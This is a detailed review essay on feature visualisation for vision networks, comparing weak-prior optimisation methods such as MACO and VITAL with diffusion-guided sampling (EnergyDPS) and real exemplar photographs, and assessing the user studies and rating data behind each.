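A simple way to reduce the static produced by unconstrained optimisation is to shift, rotate or resize the image at random before each step, so that the optimiser maximises the average E[s(τ(x))] over random transformations τ. For example, a checkerboard of one-pixel squares might raise the activation in one alignment and lower it by the same amount when the black and white squares swap places. A one-pixel shift swaps them, so the effects cancel on average and drawing the pattern does not raise the average. The same shift barely changes a curve 50 pixels long.

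*Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* describes its optimisation as unconstrained, but it also shifted the image by up to 8 pixels, rotated it by up to 10 degrees, and rescaled it by factors between 0.8 and 1.2.

Other methods suppress high frequencies. Some penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, and others blur the image after each step, which in effect penalises higher frequencies more. Real edges also contain high frequencies, so both approaches weaken edges along with the noise.

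A gentler option is to filter the gradient rather than the image. High frequencies then build up slowly, but they can still appear if the unit's gradient consistently favours them. *Feature Visualization* identifies this as preconditioning, a standard tool in optimisation. Preconditioning doesn't move the peaks of s(x), but it changes which peak the optimiser reaches.

Networks trained to resist adversarial examples depend less on an image prior. Fel and colleagues, citing Engstrom and others, note that static is less common in images optimised for these networks. If such an image is readable, much of its readability comes from the network rather than the prior. Advocates of weak priors want this, but it doesn't help someone who has to explain an ordinary network.

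The older remedies stop working on recent networks. Olah and his co-authors needed about a dozen kinds of transformation for VGG, an older classifier, and Fel and colleagues say that no number of transformations is enough for modern networks. Fel's team optimised images for all 1,000 output classes of a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. On average, these images had far more high-frequency energy than ImageNet photographs do.

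### MACO

Fel and colleagues therefore fix the frequencies in advance. A Fourier transform F writes an image as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). Their method, MACO, sets the magnitudes to their averages over natural photographs, r, and optimises only the phases φ:

φ* = argmax E[s(τ(F⁻¹(r·e^(iφ))))],

where F⁻¹ turns the waves back into pixels. They chose to optimise phase because people recognise objects mainly by phase. There is no penalty weight λ to tune, and only two transformations remain, random cropping and a little added noise. Fixing the magnitudes also fixes the image's overall contrast, so the optimiser can't raise the activation just by making everything more vivid.

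The magnitude constraint limits harsh static but doesn't determine any shapes, since an image with natural magnitudes and random phases looks like cloudy noise. Fel and colleagues therefore overstate its effect when they write that it keeps the images in the space of natural images, and *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) repeats the claim. For an advocate of weak priors, the lack of shape information is an advantage, because an average spectrum doesn't contain objects such as dogs or branches.

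Other networks classify MACO's images as intended much more often than those of the older Fourier method. Fel and colleagues optimised images for output classes of the classifier ResNetV2 and showed them to six other classifiers. Depending on the classifier, 82% to 97% of MACO's images received the intended label, compared with 20% to 64% for the older method. MACO's images were only slightly closer to real photographs, with an FID of 313 against 318. These tests covered output classes, so they don't show how well MACO works on internal units.

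On a vision transformer called FlexiViT, the full method reached an average class activation of 5.1 with an FID of 211. Removing the cropping, the noise and the mask that hides unimportant areas raised the activation to 11.7 and the FID to 325. So even these light constraints cut the activation by more than half. Perhaps the lost activation came only from patterns that no photograph contains, in which case losing it does no harm, but we can't tell from these figures. Fel and colleagues concede that an informative image may have to depart from the natural spectrum, especially to reveal a cue that the network shouldn't be using.

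### VITAL

Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, find that MACO's images for recent networks still repeat the same fragment many times. They reject generators for the same reason as Fel and colleagues, but they also stop maximising the activation. Instead, they optimise an image until its activations in several earlier layers are distributed like those of reference images. For an output unit, the references are photographs of its class, and for an internal neuron they are the patches of photographs that activate it most strongly.

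For each channel, the method sorts the activations over all positions in the new image. It does the same for each reference image and averages the sorted values rank by rank, then penalises the squared difference between the new image's value and the average at each rank. Suppose a channel detects eyes, and its sorted activations at four positions average 0, 0, 1 and 9 across the references. A new image covered in eyes might give 0, 8, 9 and 9. The squared differences are 0, 64, 64 and 0, so the optimiser has to remove the extra eyes to reduce the penalty, whereas plain maximisation would keep adding them.

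Sorting discards positions, so an image can have the right number of eyes in the wrong places. This may partly explain why VITAL, like competing methods, has trouble with complex spatial arrangements, a limitation Görgün and colleagues acknowledge.

Matching can also reproduce irrelevant backgrounds. If the patches that activate a beak neuron tend to include grass, matching them will favour images with grass. The researchers therefore multiply each activation by a relevance score, which estimates how much that activation contributed to the neuron and is calculated by tracing the neuron's activation backwards through the network. Grass that contributes nothing gets a score near zero and drops out of the comparison.

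VITAL uses a prior of intermediate strength. It has no generator, and apart from the references it uses only light penalties on roughness and overall size. But the references are real photographs, and their statistics largely determine what the new image contains. Only the relevance scores, which are estimates, filter out irrelevant background such as grass. An object that would activate the neuron but isn't in the dataset is unlikely to appear. As with a generator, viewers therefore can't tell what came from the network, though they can at least look through the references.

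### One unit, several images

With a weak prior, the result can also depend on where the optimiser starts. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) examined a classifier's "grocery store" unit, which responds to rows of fruit, a scene with a cashier and a shop front seen from the car park. No single image can show all of these properly. They suspected that earlier methods produced jumbled fragments because different parts of the image were developing into different kinds of example.

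They solved this by choosing the starting points deliberately. For each output class, they took about 1,300 training photographs and sorted them into ten clusters by how the network represented them. They then averaged the 15 photographs nearest each cluster's centre and used the blurry result as a starting point. For the "bell pepper" unit, this produced separate images of a single red pepper, several yellow peppers, and green peppers on the plant.

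Units in the first two layers had no noticeably different facets (the researchers' term for these kinds of example), but the facets became more varied from the third layer on. One neuron in the sixth layer seemed to combine a turtle with a scuba diver. Its top photographs also included whales and sharks, so "something underwater" may describe it best.

Some runs for the "fishing reel" unit support keeping the prior weak. They started from an image containing a fish, and the optimiser added more fish instead of a reel, which suggests that fish themselves raise the unit's activation. If a strong prior had produced a fish beside a reel, the viewer couldn't have told whether the fish was there because the unit responds to fish or only because fish and reels tend to appear together in photographs.

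The method has limits. The researchers set the number of clusters by hand, and starting points as different as a photocopier and a truck sometimes led to the same image of a yellow dog.

*Feature Visualization* produces varied images without using photographs, by optimising several images together and penalising similarity between them. A single image optimised for one neuron looked like the top of a dog's head. The varied set suggested that the neuron mostly responds to fur texture, and photographs were broadly consistent with this, including one of a spoon with a similar texture and colour. However, forcing the images to differ can introduce unrelated details, such as eyes.

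### Features inside a diffusion model

The starting image matters even more in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (Szokalski and Modrzejewski, 2026). It uses weak-prior methods to study units inside Stable Diffusion, so the image generator is itself the network under study. The method is called latent visualisation by optimisation.

A unit in a diffusion model may be active only at certain noise levels, so the researchers first find up to three denoising steps at which it is most often among the strongest. They then optimise a clean latent by gradient ascent for one of these steps. Adding the noise the network expects at that step before each pass helped some units and harmed others, so they tried both and kept the better result. Random transformations and gradient filtering suppress static, and penalties keep the latent's values within the range the decoder can handle. The optimisation takes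 about a minute per feature.

Single channels mostly produced mixed images. One produced eyes, noses, paws and feathers, and its top dataset images showed dogs, cats and bears. SAE features from the same layer were much clearer. Feature 9984 produced strokes running from top left to bottom right, and its dataset images shared this diagonal composition but no common object or texture. A weak prior helps here because a photographic prior would have to show the diagonal through some object, and a viewer might name that object instead of the diagonal.

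The evidence is limited to one layer of one model, and the researchers chose the settings and judged the results by eye. The image for feature 9984 also produced an activation of 10.6, well above the feature's usual maximum of 3 to 4.

The method also depends on a strong prior at the start. In the researchers' tests, every run that began from random noise collapsed into static. To get readable images, they had Stable Diffusion generate an image with the feature artificially amplified, then optimised from there. The content of that starting image can come from parts of the network other than the feature, though not from outside the network, since Stable Diffusion is also the network under study. At one denoising step, a feature whose images otherwise showed human figures produced only a plain image resembling its starting point.

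The regularisers also affected the content. Feature 14 looked like a muddy crowd under weak regularisation and like a cable under stronger regularisation. The dataset images showed cable-like structures, so the stronger setting was probably more accurate.

### Regularisers as priors

Supporters of strong priors can reply that every regulariser is already a prior. Maximising s(x) − λR(x) amounts to finding the peak of a tilted distribution in which exp(−λR(x)) takes the place of p(x). Nguyen and colleagues already used "regularizers" and "priors" as synonyms in 2016. Each constraint therefore implies a view of which images are probable:

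| Constraint | Implied prior |
|---|---|
| None | All images are equally probable, including static |
| Penalty on the sum of squared pixel values | Each pixel varies independently around mid-grey |
| Penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels | Flat, smooth images are the most probable |
| MACO's fixed magnitudes | All images with the average spectrum are equally probable |

None of these is a good description of photographs. A typical sample from the second is grey static.

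The formula fits some techniques better than others. Using random transformations is equivalent to subtracting R(x) = s(x) − E[s(τ(x))]. Because R(x) contains the unit's own activation, the implied prior differs from unit to unit, whereas p(x) is the same for all of them. Filtering the gradient or choosing a starting image changes which peak the optimiser finds, but not the objective. These techniques are priors only in the loose sense that they favour some images over others.

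The reply shows that "prior-free" is the wrong name for any of these methods, but it doesn't show that a stronger prior is harmless, because priors differ in what they can add. An image model can add a dog that looks just as convincing as anything the unit is responsible for, whereas a smoothness penalty can blur an edge but can't add an object. Weak priors produce errors that are easier to notice, such as static and repeated fragments, but those errors can also obscure the real signal.

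The better prior depends on the question. A researcher who wants to know what usually activates a unit needs information about which images are common, which a weak prior lacks. But a photographic prior makes it harder to test whether rings alone would activate the unit, because it can add other content to the image. Running MACO and EnergyDPS on the same unit would help separate the unit's contribution from the image model's, since a branch that appears only with EnergyDPS probably came from the image model. VITAL would be less useful for this comparison because its references may contain the same branches.

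## The case for showing real images, and what tests on people find

Showing people dataset exemplars doesn't require an image prior. The exemplars are real photographs, so they can't contain static or objects that an image generator invented.

Finding real images also takes less time than generating images with EnergyDPS for anyone who wants to look at more than about 11 features. Zhou and colleagues report the opposite because they count a full scan of ImageNet as the time needed for a single sample. On one H100, the scan took them 4,252 seconds, or about 71 minutes, compared with 96 seconds for one EnergyDPS image. But passing a photograph through DINOv3 and the transcoder gives the activation of every feature at once, so one scan can find the top four photographs for all of them. Generating four EnergyDPS images takes 384 seconds per feature, or more than four days for 1,000 features.

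The best evidence for exemplars comes from experiments between 2020 and 2023 that compared them with synthetic images. Those images came from the pixel-optimisation method in *Feature Visualization*, so the results are not direct evidence about diffusion guidance. But they do show how well a newer method has to perform to be worth using.

### Predicting which photograph activates a unit

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether people could predict the activations of channels in GoogLeNet. On each trial, a participant saw two new photographs, one that activated the channel very strongly and one that activated it very weakly, and had to pick the first. The participant also saw nine reference images that strongly activated the channel and nine that activated it very weakly.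 The references were either all photographs or all synthetic.

In the first experiment, ten people chose correctly 92% of the time with photographs and 82% with synthetic images. Without reference images they scored close to 50%, the level expected from guessing. With photographs they were also more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster. In a second experiment with 23 people, accuracy was 91% with photographs and 72% with synthetic images. Experts on neural networks did no better than other participants. When people saw only one strongly activating image, accuracy fell to 73% for a photograph and about 65% for a synthetic image, so papers that show a single image per unit leave out a lot of useful information.

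The task may favour photographs, because the reference and test images are both extreme examples of the same kind of picture. If all the references show beaches, a participant can pick the beach without knowing whether the channel responds to sand, water or sky. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations are meant to help us understand how a network responds to natural images. That is a fair defence of the task as a test of prediction, but it doesn't show that participants knew which part of the image mattered.

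### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, removed most of this shortcut. They made two copies of a strongly activating photograph and covered a different square in each, one placed to reduce the channel's activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation. Because both copies show the same scene, participants could no longer find the answer from a general resemblance to the references.

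The researchers recruited 323 crowd workers and analysed the responses of 50 for each type of reference image. Accuracy was 60% with no references, about 68% with synthetic images, and 66% to 67% with photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch. Only the condition without references differed significantly from the others. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the crowd workers, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores.

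Neither kind of reference image helped much. Participants could have scored 63% without any references by always choosing the copy that left the main object visible. Photographs no longer had the advantage they had in the earlier task, most likely because much of it came from overall resemblance. However, the squares were all 90 × 90 pixels, and a finer test might have found a difference between the two kinds of reference.

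### Less extreme photographs

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the first task with 767 units from nine networks and more than 1,900 crowd workers. With photographs as references, accuracy was about 80% for every network, and newer or larger networks were no easier to understand than GoogLeNet. Photographs were more helpful than synthetic images in every network where the researchers compared them, including one trained to resist adversarial examples, although that network's synthetic images were significantly more helpful than those of the ordinary version. The comparison left out vision transformers because the researchers found no method they considered sound for making synthetic images for these networks.

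The researchers then made the questions slightly harder for two of the networks. The references stayed the same, but the test photographs now came from the 99th percentile of activation instead of the very top, so they still activated the unit more than 99% of photographs do. Accuracy fell sharply with real references and nearly to chance with synthetic ones. At the 95th percentile, which the researchers tested only with real references, accuracy was lower still. Units that were easy to predict in the original task weren't reliably easy in the harder one.

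People probably learn less from seeing only a unit's top-activating images than their scores on extreme examples suggest. The weak predictions of the language model that Gu and colleagues tested, which was also given only top-activating images, fit this explanation. It seems less likely that the strongest photographs activate a unit for a different reason from the rest. A separate cluster of very high activations would have suggested this, but the researchers looked for one and found a single peak with a smooth tail.

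This problem affects every method that shows only what activates a unit most, including EnergyDPS when its target is the activation of the top four photographs.

### User studies of MACO and VITAL

Fel and colleagues used the occlusion task to compare MACO with the older Fourier method. Their 174 online participants saw images for output classes of three classifiers, or no images. People who saw MACO's images did significantly better than people who saw the older method's images, who did no better than people who saw none. Masking the unimportant parts of MACO's images made no significant difference.

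The study shows that MACO improves on the older method on the networks it covered. It didn't compare MACO's images with real photographs, so it can't show whether they are as useful as exemplars. Output classes are also a relatively easy case, because a participant who recognises a picture of a tiger can guess that covering the tiger will lower the activation. An internal unit may respond to something that has no name.

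Görgün and colleagues gave 58 people three tasks. In one, participants rated from 1 to 5 how well a generated image matched a class name. In another, they rated how closely an image generated for an internal neuron resembled the photograph patches that most activate that neuron. VITAL's images received far more ratings of 4 and 5 than its competitors' images in both tasks. But VITAL constructs its images to match the statistics of such patches, so the second task partly tests whether the method does what it was designed to do. The task also uses the real patches as the right answer, and if they are, a researcher could simply look at them.

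The third task is more informative. Participants described a class image in their own words, without seeing the class name, and a text model measured how close each description was to the name. The median similarity was more than 0.2 higher for VITAL than for the other methods. The researchers also used CLIP to classify the images, and it was right for 67% of VITAL's images from ResNet50, 13% of MACO's and 69% of real photographs. VITAL's class images are clearly recognisable, but neither result is much evidence about internal neurons, which have no correct name to compare with.

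### Objections to real images

A collection of photographs is finite, so it may not contain the most informative image. Zhou and colleagues point out that weighting the photographs by exp(βs), instead of applying a cut-off, doesn't solve this. With strong weighting, nearly all the weight goes to a few photographs. If three photographs have activations of 16, 15 and 14, setting β to 2 gives the first one 87% of the weight. A generator can produce combinations that aren't in the collection, though it also learned from a finite set of photographs.

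The top photographs may also repeat one extreme type, like the tennis balls that hid a feature's weaker response to the court, and a strict cut-off can leave many examples close to the boundary. Both problems come largely from how researchers choose the photographs. They could choose photographs from several levels of activation, or sort them into clusters first, as Nguyen and colleagues did to find starting points for optimisation. In tests, people who had seen only the most extreme photographs had trouble with less extreme ones, which is a good reason to show a wider range.

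Cues that appear together, like the bird and its branch, are harder to deal with. Görgün and colleagues give an example with a neuron that detects ears. One channel in an earlier layer responds strongly to the photograph's background. Their analysis suggests that this response is irrelevant to the ear neuron, which a viewer couldn't tell from the photograph alone.

In the occlusion experiment, people who saw photographs did no worse than people who saw synthetic images, which suggests that photographs don't seriously mislead people about which part of an image matters. However, a 90 × 90 square may be too coarse to separate an eye from the face around it. EnergyDPS doesn't separate such cues either, because the tilt keeps ordinary backgrounds. Researchers have to change the image or the network to separate them.

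### The EnergyDPS rating study

In their main evaluation of EnergyDPS, Zhou and colleagues had four people and two AI models rate images for 100 randomly chosen features from their DINOv3 transcoder. For each feature, the raters saw a grid of four images from one method, without the method's name. They wrote a short description of what the images had in common, then scored how clear the shared concept was. A score of 1 meant that they couldn't really see a shared concept or that the images were too unclear, and 4 meant that the concept was very clear and the images strongly supported it.

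| Rater | EnergyDPS | MACO | DiffExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human 1 | 2.90 | 2.77 | 1.77 |
| Human 2 | 2.31 | 1.97 | 1.85 |
| Human 3 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 2.24 |
| Human 4 | 2.73 | 2.31 | 1.31 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.90 | 2.09 | 2.14 |
| Gemini-3-flash-lite | 3.09 | 2.57 | 1.90 |

The reported human averages are 2.92 for EnergyDPS, 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for DiffExplainer. These figures match the averages of only the first three human raters. With all four raters included, the averages are 2.88 for EnergyDPS, 2.02 for MACO and 1.79 for DiffExplainer. EnergyDPS still has a clear lead, but MACO now scores higher than DiffExplainer.

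All six raters put EnergyDPS first, which is good evidence that its image sets look more coherent. The size of its lead over MACO is much less certain. Human 3 gave MACO an average of 1.02, so almost every MACO grid must have received the lowest possible score, while Human 1 rated MACO only 0.13 points below EnergyDPS. Without Human 3, the average lead among the human raters falls from 0.86 to 0.30. The researchers don't give error margins. If a rater's scores typically vary by about one point between features, an average over 100 features has a standard error of about 0.1, so the difference in Human 1's ratings could easily be chance. EnergyDPS's lead over DiffExplainer is more consistent, ranging from 0.46 to 1.42 points across all raters.

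The scoring scale also combines how clear the concept is with how informative the images are. Raters were supposed to give a low score if either was poor, so a set of distorted images could lose points even if its subject was recognisable. Hiding the method's name doesn't help, because MACO's images look very different from photographs.

A rater can also give a high score to a misleading set. Four nearly identical pictures clearly share a concept, even if the unit also responds to several other things. An accurate set for AlexNet's face neuron, which would include windows, would probably score badly. The risk of misleading sets scoring well matters especially for EnergyDPS, because there is evidence that the sampler it is based on produces too little variety.

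The written descriptions have a similar weakness. The researchers converted them into CLIP text vectors and measured how much these varied between raters, giving more weight to descriptions with higher scores. The variance was 0.251 for EnergyDPS, 0.264 for DiffExplainer and 0.292 for MACO. Lower variance means the raters agreed more about what they saw in the pictures, but raters can agree on a description that is wrong for the feature. The researchers didn't use the descriptions to predict the feature's activation, though they could do so fairly easily by finding new photographs that fit each description and measuring how strongly they activate the feature.

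Given the earlier experiments, the most important omission is a comparison with real photographs. The researchers show the top four ImageNet photographs next to generated images in their figures and used the activation of those photographs to set the target for every method, but they didn't ask the raters to score them. We therefore don't know whether a gallery of these photographs would have scored better or worse than EnergyDPS's 2.88.

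### Image-quality scores

Zhou and colleagues also used two automatic scores, QualiCLIP and NRQM, which estimate the quality of a picture without comparing it to an original. Higher is better for both. The averages for the 100 features are:

| Method | Activation | QualiCLIP | NRQM |
|---|---|---|---|
| EnergyDPS | 16.20 | 0.579 | 6.78 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.34 | 0.326 | 6.75 |
| MACO | 16.51 | 0.423 | 4.49 |

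EnergyDPS scores much higher than the other methods on QualiCLIP but about the same as DiffExplainer on NRQM. The researchers describe its NRQM as comparable to MACO's and higher than DiffExplainer's, which doesn't match their averages. The two metrics also rank the other methods differently. NRQM varies erratically between individual features, too. MACO scored 8.16 on feature 9863, close to EnergyDPS's 8.86, but only 3.76 on feature 4831.

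The results also depend on the layer. In layer 25, EnergyDPS and MACO had almost the same QualiCLIP scores (0.428 and 0.427), though EnergyDPS still did much better on NRQM.

Neither score uses the unit, and one of the researchers' experiments suggests that a high score can be misleading. They replaced EnergyDPS's image model with one trained only on 70,000 pictures of faces. The QualiCLIP score fell to 0.479, still higher than the scores for MACO and DiffExplainer. Many of the 100 features presumably have nothing to do with faces, so it's hard to believe that a model of faces explained them better than both other methods.

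The opposite error is also possible. A score that rewards photographic quality might well give a poor rating to concentric circles, which turned out to be an informative image for the brain's face region. Fel and colleagues caution that a good result on their own measures of realism doesn't necessarily mean the images help people understand the network.

### Neurons and SAE features

Zhou and colleagues used the same 1-to-4 scale to check whether SAE features are easier to interpret than neurons. They generated four EnergyDPS images for each of 100 random neurons and 100 random features, and GPT-5.4 scored them. The average score was 2.24 for neurons and 2.90 for features. With 2.5 as the threshold for success, 28% of neurons and 74% of features passed.

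With 100 units of each kind, a difference of 46 percentage points is far too large to be due to chance, and we would expect it from superposition. This is the clearest evidence in the study for examining SAE features instead of neurons, at least with this sampler.

This result comes from a single AI rater, though, and in the main study GPT-5.4 and Gemini scored the same MACO images almost half a point apart. The experiment also can't show whether the difference comes from the units or the sampler. EnergyDPS may work less well on neurons for some other reason, such as not activating them strongly enough, and the researchers don't report the activations it reached. Having people score the top photographs for the same neurons and features would show whether the difference remains without a generator.

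Researchers can still study a neuron with a low score. In the earlier experiments, participants used photographs to predict extreme activations of individual channels and other ordinary units, and they were right about 80% to 90% of the time. They might have done even better with SAE features, which those experiments didn't include.

### A test that would settle the question

To find out whether EnergyDPS helps people understand a unit, researchers should ask people to predict what the unit does. The existing experiments provide most of the design. Participants would see four images for a DINOv3 feature, either generated by EnergyDPS, MACO or DiffExplainer, or taken from the ImageNet photographs that activate it most. A control group would see no images. Each set of images should activate the feature about equally, as in the existing study.

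Participants would then answer two kinds of question about new photographs that neither the image model nor the transcoder had seen in training. In the first kind, they would choose which of two photographs activates the feature more. The pairs should include moderate activations as well as extremes, because earlier galleries failed on moderate ones. For a rare feature, even the 99th percentile over the whole dataset may be zero, so the researchers should calculate percentiles only over photographs that activate the feature. The two photographs should also be similar overall, so that participants can't rely on a general resemblance. In the second kind, participants would see two copies of one photograph with different parts covered and choose the copy that activates the feature more.

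The cost would be modest. Zimmermann and colleagues had 30 people judge each of 84 units per network, which gave about 2,500 responses per network. With that many responses per gallery and 70% accuracy, the measured difference between two galleries would typically be off by about 1.3 percentage points through chance, and somewhat more if features vary a lot. Five groups and two kinds of question would need about 25,000 responses. The Zimmermann team's estimate for testing all of GoogLeNet works out to roughly 12 cents per response, so paying the participants would cost about $3,000.

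If EnergyDPS beat real photographs on moderate activations, that would be strong evidence for sampling from a distribution. If it also beat them on the covered photographs, that would suggest that its images help people see which part of a scene matters. If it did no better than photographs on either test, its high clarity ratings would be a poor reason to spend 96 seconds on each image.

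## How much of the picture comes from the image model

In guided diffusion, the unit's gradient pushes the picture towards whatever raises the activation, and the diffusion model supplies everything else. The diffusion model can mislead a viewer by adding things that don't affect the unit, such as a branch under a bird. It can also leave out things that activate the unit strongly, and a viewer can't notice what is missing.

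### A preference that the samples don't show

Suppose 1% of ordinary images contain something that gives a unit an activation of 5, and nearly all the rest give it zero. An unnatural pattern, such as a particular kind of static, gives it 10, but only one ordinary image in a billion contains that pattern. In the tilted distribution, the ratio of the natural kind to the pattern is

(0.01 · e^(5β)) / (10⁻⁹ · e^(10β)) = 10⁷ · e^(−5β).

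The pattern excites the unit twice as much, yet it stays the rarer of the two until β exceeds log(10⁷)/5, or about 3.2.

| β | Average activation | Share of samples showing the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 1 in 110,000 |
| 2 | 4.99 | 0.2% |
| 3 | 6.2 | 25% |
| 4 | 9.9 | 98% |

Reaching an average activation of 5, the highest the natural kind reaches, requires a β of about 2.07. Only about 0.3% of samples then show the pattern, so a gallery of four has roughly a 1% chance of including it. Zhou and colleagues choose their targets similarly, by matching the activation of the top ImageNet photographs.

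With the cap on guidance, no value of β corrects the omission. If the guidance switches off above an activation of 5, the tilt weights the pattern and the natural kind equally, so the natural kind stays ten million times as common.

Even without a cap, a real diffusion model may never produce the pattern. ImageNet has about 1.3 million training photographs, so the chance that any of them contains the pattern is about 0.1%. The model would have to estimate the pattern's probability purely by extrapolating, and its estimate could easily be far below one in a billion. Guidance is also unlikely to steer sampling toward the pattern, because backpropagating through the diffusion model removes most changes that don't resemble differences between plausible photographs.

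A natural-looking image is the right answer if the network will only process ordinary photographs, where the omitted pattern will almost never appear, but not if the researcher wants to know what the unit computes or whether an attacker could activate it. The concentric circles that excite models of the brain's face region are a real example of such a pattern, since bare rings are rare in photographs.

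### Changing the image model or the guidance

Zhou and colleagues accept that their images "should be understood relative to the chosen prior", and they tested this by switching to the image model trained only on faces. The switch lowered QualiCLIP by 0.1 but lowered NRQM only slightly, from 6.78 to 6.74. They conclude that a narrow prior can distort the samples and make the explanations worse.

The conclusion is plausible, but both scores measure picture quality, and the dispute is about what viewers take the feature to mean. Suppose a feature responds to a certain curve. The ImageNet model might draw the curve as a bird's neck and the face model as a jawline. Both pictures could be sharp, and both scores could stay the same, while viewers would get completely different ideas of the feature. A worse picture can also still suggest the right idea.

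The researchers could test for this by collecting written descriptions and using CLIP to compare them, as they did in their rating study. If descriptions of the same feature differed more between the two image models than between two people looking at the same images, the image model would be changing the feature's apparent meaning.

"Explaining the Internal Features of Vision Models with Guided Diffusion Sampling" varies the strength of the guidance for feature 81, whose top images seem to show heart shapes. As the average activation rises, the guided images move steadily further from unguided ones. In a related test, the paper starts from one reference image and generates versions with increasing activation. Their perceptual distance from the reference, measured with LPIPS, also grows.

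These tests rule out the worst possibility, that the diffusion model produces its usual pictures regardless of the unit. But they can't measure how much of a guided picture still comes from the diffusion model. If guidance added a red heart to every image and changed nothing else, the distance from unguided samples would rise even though the diffusion model had supplied everything except the heart. In the shark experiment, very different pictures activated a feature about equally, which suggests that the feature leaves much of the picture for the diffusion model to determine.

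The feature whose images change from a tennis court to a tennis ball shows how varying the guidance strength can help to separate what a feature responds to from what the diffusion model adds. At high activations, every image contains a ball but the surroundings vary, so the surroundings probably come from the diffusion model. It is harder to tell where the court in the weaker images comes from. Many of those images activate the feature without an obvious ball, so the feature could be responding to the court as a whole, the green surface, the white lines, or a trace of a ball too faint to notice.

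An element that appears in every strong image doesn't always come from the unit, either. If tennis balls in the training photographs nearly always lay on courts, the strong images would all show courts too, whether or not courts affected the feature. So surroundings that vary are good evidence that the feature doesn't depend much on them, but a court in every image would be only weak evidence that the feature depends on courts. Zhou and colleagues present the case as an illustration and show it for only one feature.

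### Whether image models match human judgements of naturalness

The case for a strong prior assumes that the diffusion model assigns high probability to mostly the same images that people find natural. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (Fukiage, 2026) tested this assumption on 25 open image and video generators. Fukiage added noise to an image, had each model make the prediction it was trained to make, and measured the error. A low error means, very roughly, that the image is probable under the model.

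He then altered images in ways that kept most of their content. He flipped the eyes and mouth upside down in 140 photographs of faces, and showed each face both upright and inverted. In 288 computer-rendered scenes, he made a shadow, a reflection or the direction of the light inconsistent with the rest. People rated the naturalness of every original and altered image from 1 to 5.

For most models, the increase in error correlated fairly well with the drop in human ratings. On faces, the median correlation over the 25 models was 0.75 and the best was 0.84. On the rendered scenes, the median was only 0.33 and the best was 0.64. The leading models also reproduced the Thatcher effect, in which flipped features look grotesque in an upright face but are hard to notice in an inverted one. People objected strongly to reflections with slightly wrong hues, but these raised those models' errors relatively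 little.

The agreement nearly disappeared when Fukiage used the error on a single image instead of the difference between two versions of it, with median correlations with human ratings ranging from −0.20 to 0.24. Removing a shadow could lower the error, because a scene without one is simpler. This fits the earlier finding that blank and cartoon-like images can have unusually high density under a diffusion model.

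An image model is a reasonable guide to whether a face has its eyes the right way up, but not to which of two unrelated pictures people would find more natural. Guided sampling depends on both kinds of comparison. When a unit's gradient distorts a face, the prior should counteract the distortion roughly as a person would want. When the choice is between a dog and a person, the study gives no evidence that the prior will favour the one people would expect. However, the study doesn't measure how often the models generate each kind of picture, and that frequency determines what a gallery contains.

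The results may also be somewhat optimistic for EnergyDPS. The most comparable models in the study are the JiT models, which were also trained only on ImageNet. The best of them reached a correlation of 0.58 on faces, well below the median.

Fukiage tested five standard quality scores that, like QualiCLIP and NRQM, judge a picture without a reference. Their correlations with human ratings were typically only 0.09 for faces and 0.01 for scenes. Fukiage didn't test QualiCLIP or NRQM, but if they behave similarly, a picture in the face-model experiment could have badly misplaced parts and still score well.

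### Energy-guided images for models of monkey neurons

Pierzchlewicz and colleagues cite earlier warnings that an added prior can obscure a model's own biases. They also tested whether their energy-guided images (EGG) work on a network other than the one that produced them. An image that exploits a quirk of one network should lose most of its effect on another.

Researchers used two kinds of model to predict the firing of 1,244 neurons in V4, an intermediate area of the macaque visual cortex. The Gaussian model uses features from an image classifier, while the Attention model learned from the neurons' responses alone. For 90 neurons, they generated images with one set of models and measured the response predicted by a separate set, of either the same kind or the other kind. They compared guided diffusion with gradient ascent on the pixels, in which they blurred the gradients to reduce static.

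| Images made with | Tested on | Gradient ascent | EGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian model | Gaussian model | 11.43 | 11.76 |
| Gaussian model | Attention model | 5.51 | 6.53 |
| Attention model | Attention model | 7.59 | 10.56 |
| Attention model | Gaussian model | 4.42 | 5.50 |

EGG did better in every row, and only the first difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.08). The improvement across architectures was 19% in one direction and 24% in the other. But much of the effect is still specific to one kind of model. Images made with the Gaussian model produced only 62% of the Attention model's response to its own EGG images, and images made with the Attention model produced only 47% of the Gaussian model's response to its own.

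The transfer test suggests that the prior reduces the part of the picture that depends on one network's quirks, but it doesn't show that the rest comes from the neuron. For example, a branch in the picture that neither network responds to wouldn't lower the activation when the picture is shown to the second network, so the test can't detect it.

With the diffusion model fixed, images made with the Attention model were smaller on average than images made with the Gaussian model for the same neurons, so the diffusion model can't explain the difference. The researchers found that the main pattern usually remained when the model changed, which is better evidence that the pattern belongs to the neuron.

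The researchers also varied the energy scale λ, which sets how strongly the neuron model guides the image, using values of 1, 2, 5 and 10 for 150 neurons. Predicted responses rose with λ, then levelled off or fell. At λ = 1, the images produced about the same predicted response as the best ImageNet photograph, and lower values generally brought the images closer to the top photographs. The researchers say that the features a neuron prefers remained visible as the images became more natural, but they support this with example images rather than a measurement. At the highest setting, the method failed outright for three of the 90 neurons in the main experiment.

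One task, reconstructing photographs, has a correct answer to compare with. The researchers reconstructed photographs from the predicted responses of all 1,244 neurons, using both EGG and plain gradient descent, and 45 volunteers judged EGG's version closer to the original 82% of the time. The diffusion model evidently filled the gaps with mostly suitable content. But 1,244 neurons determine far more of a picture than one does, so we can conclude little from this result about images for a single unit.

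No animal saw any of the EGG images. The study's monkey recordings come from an earlier project, which showed the animals natural images and some images made by gradient ascent. Pierzchlewicz and colleagues used those recordings to train the Attention model and to show that it predicts real neurons better than the Gaussian model. They expect EGG's images to excite real neurons at least as well as the gradient ascent images, but acknowledge that they haven't tested this.

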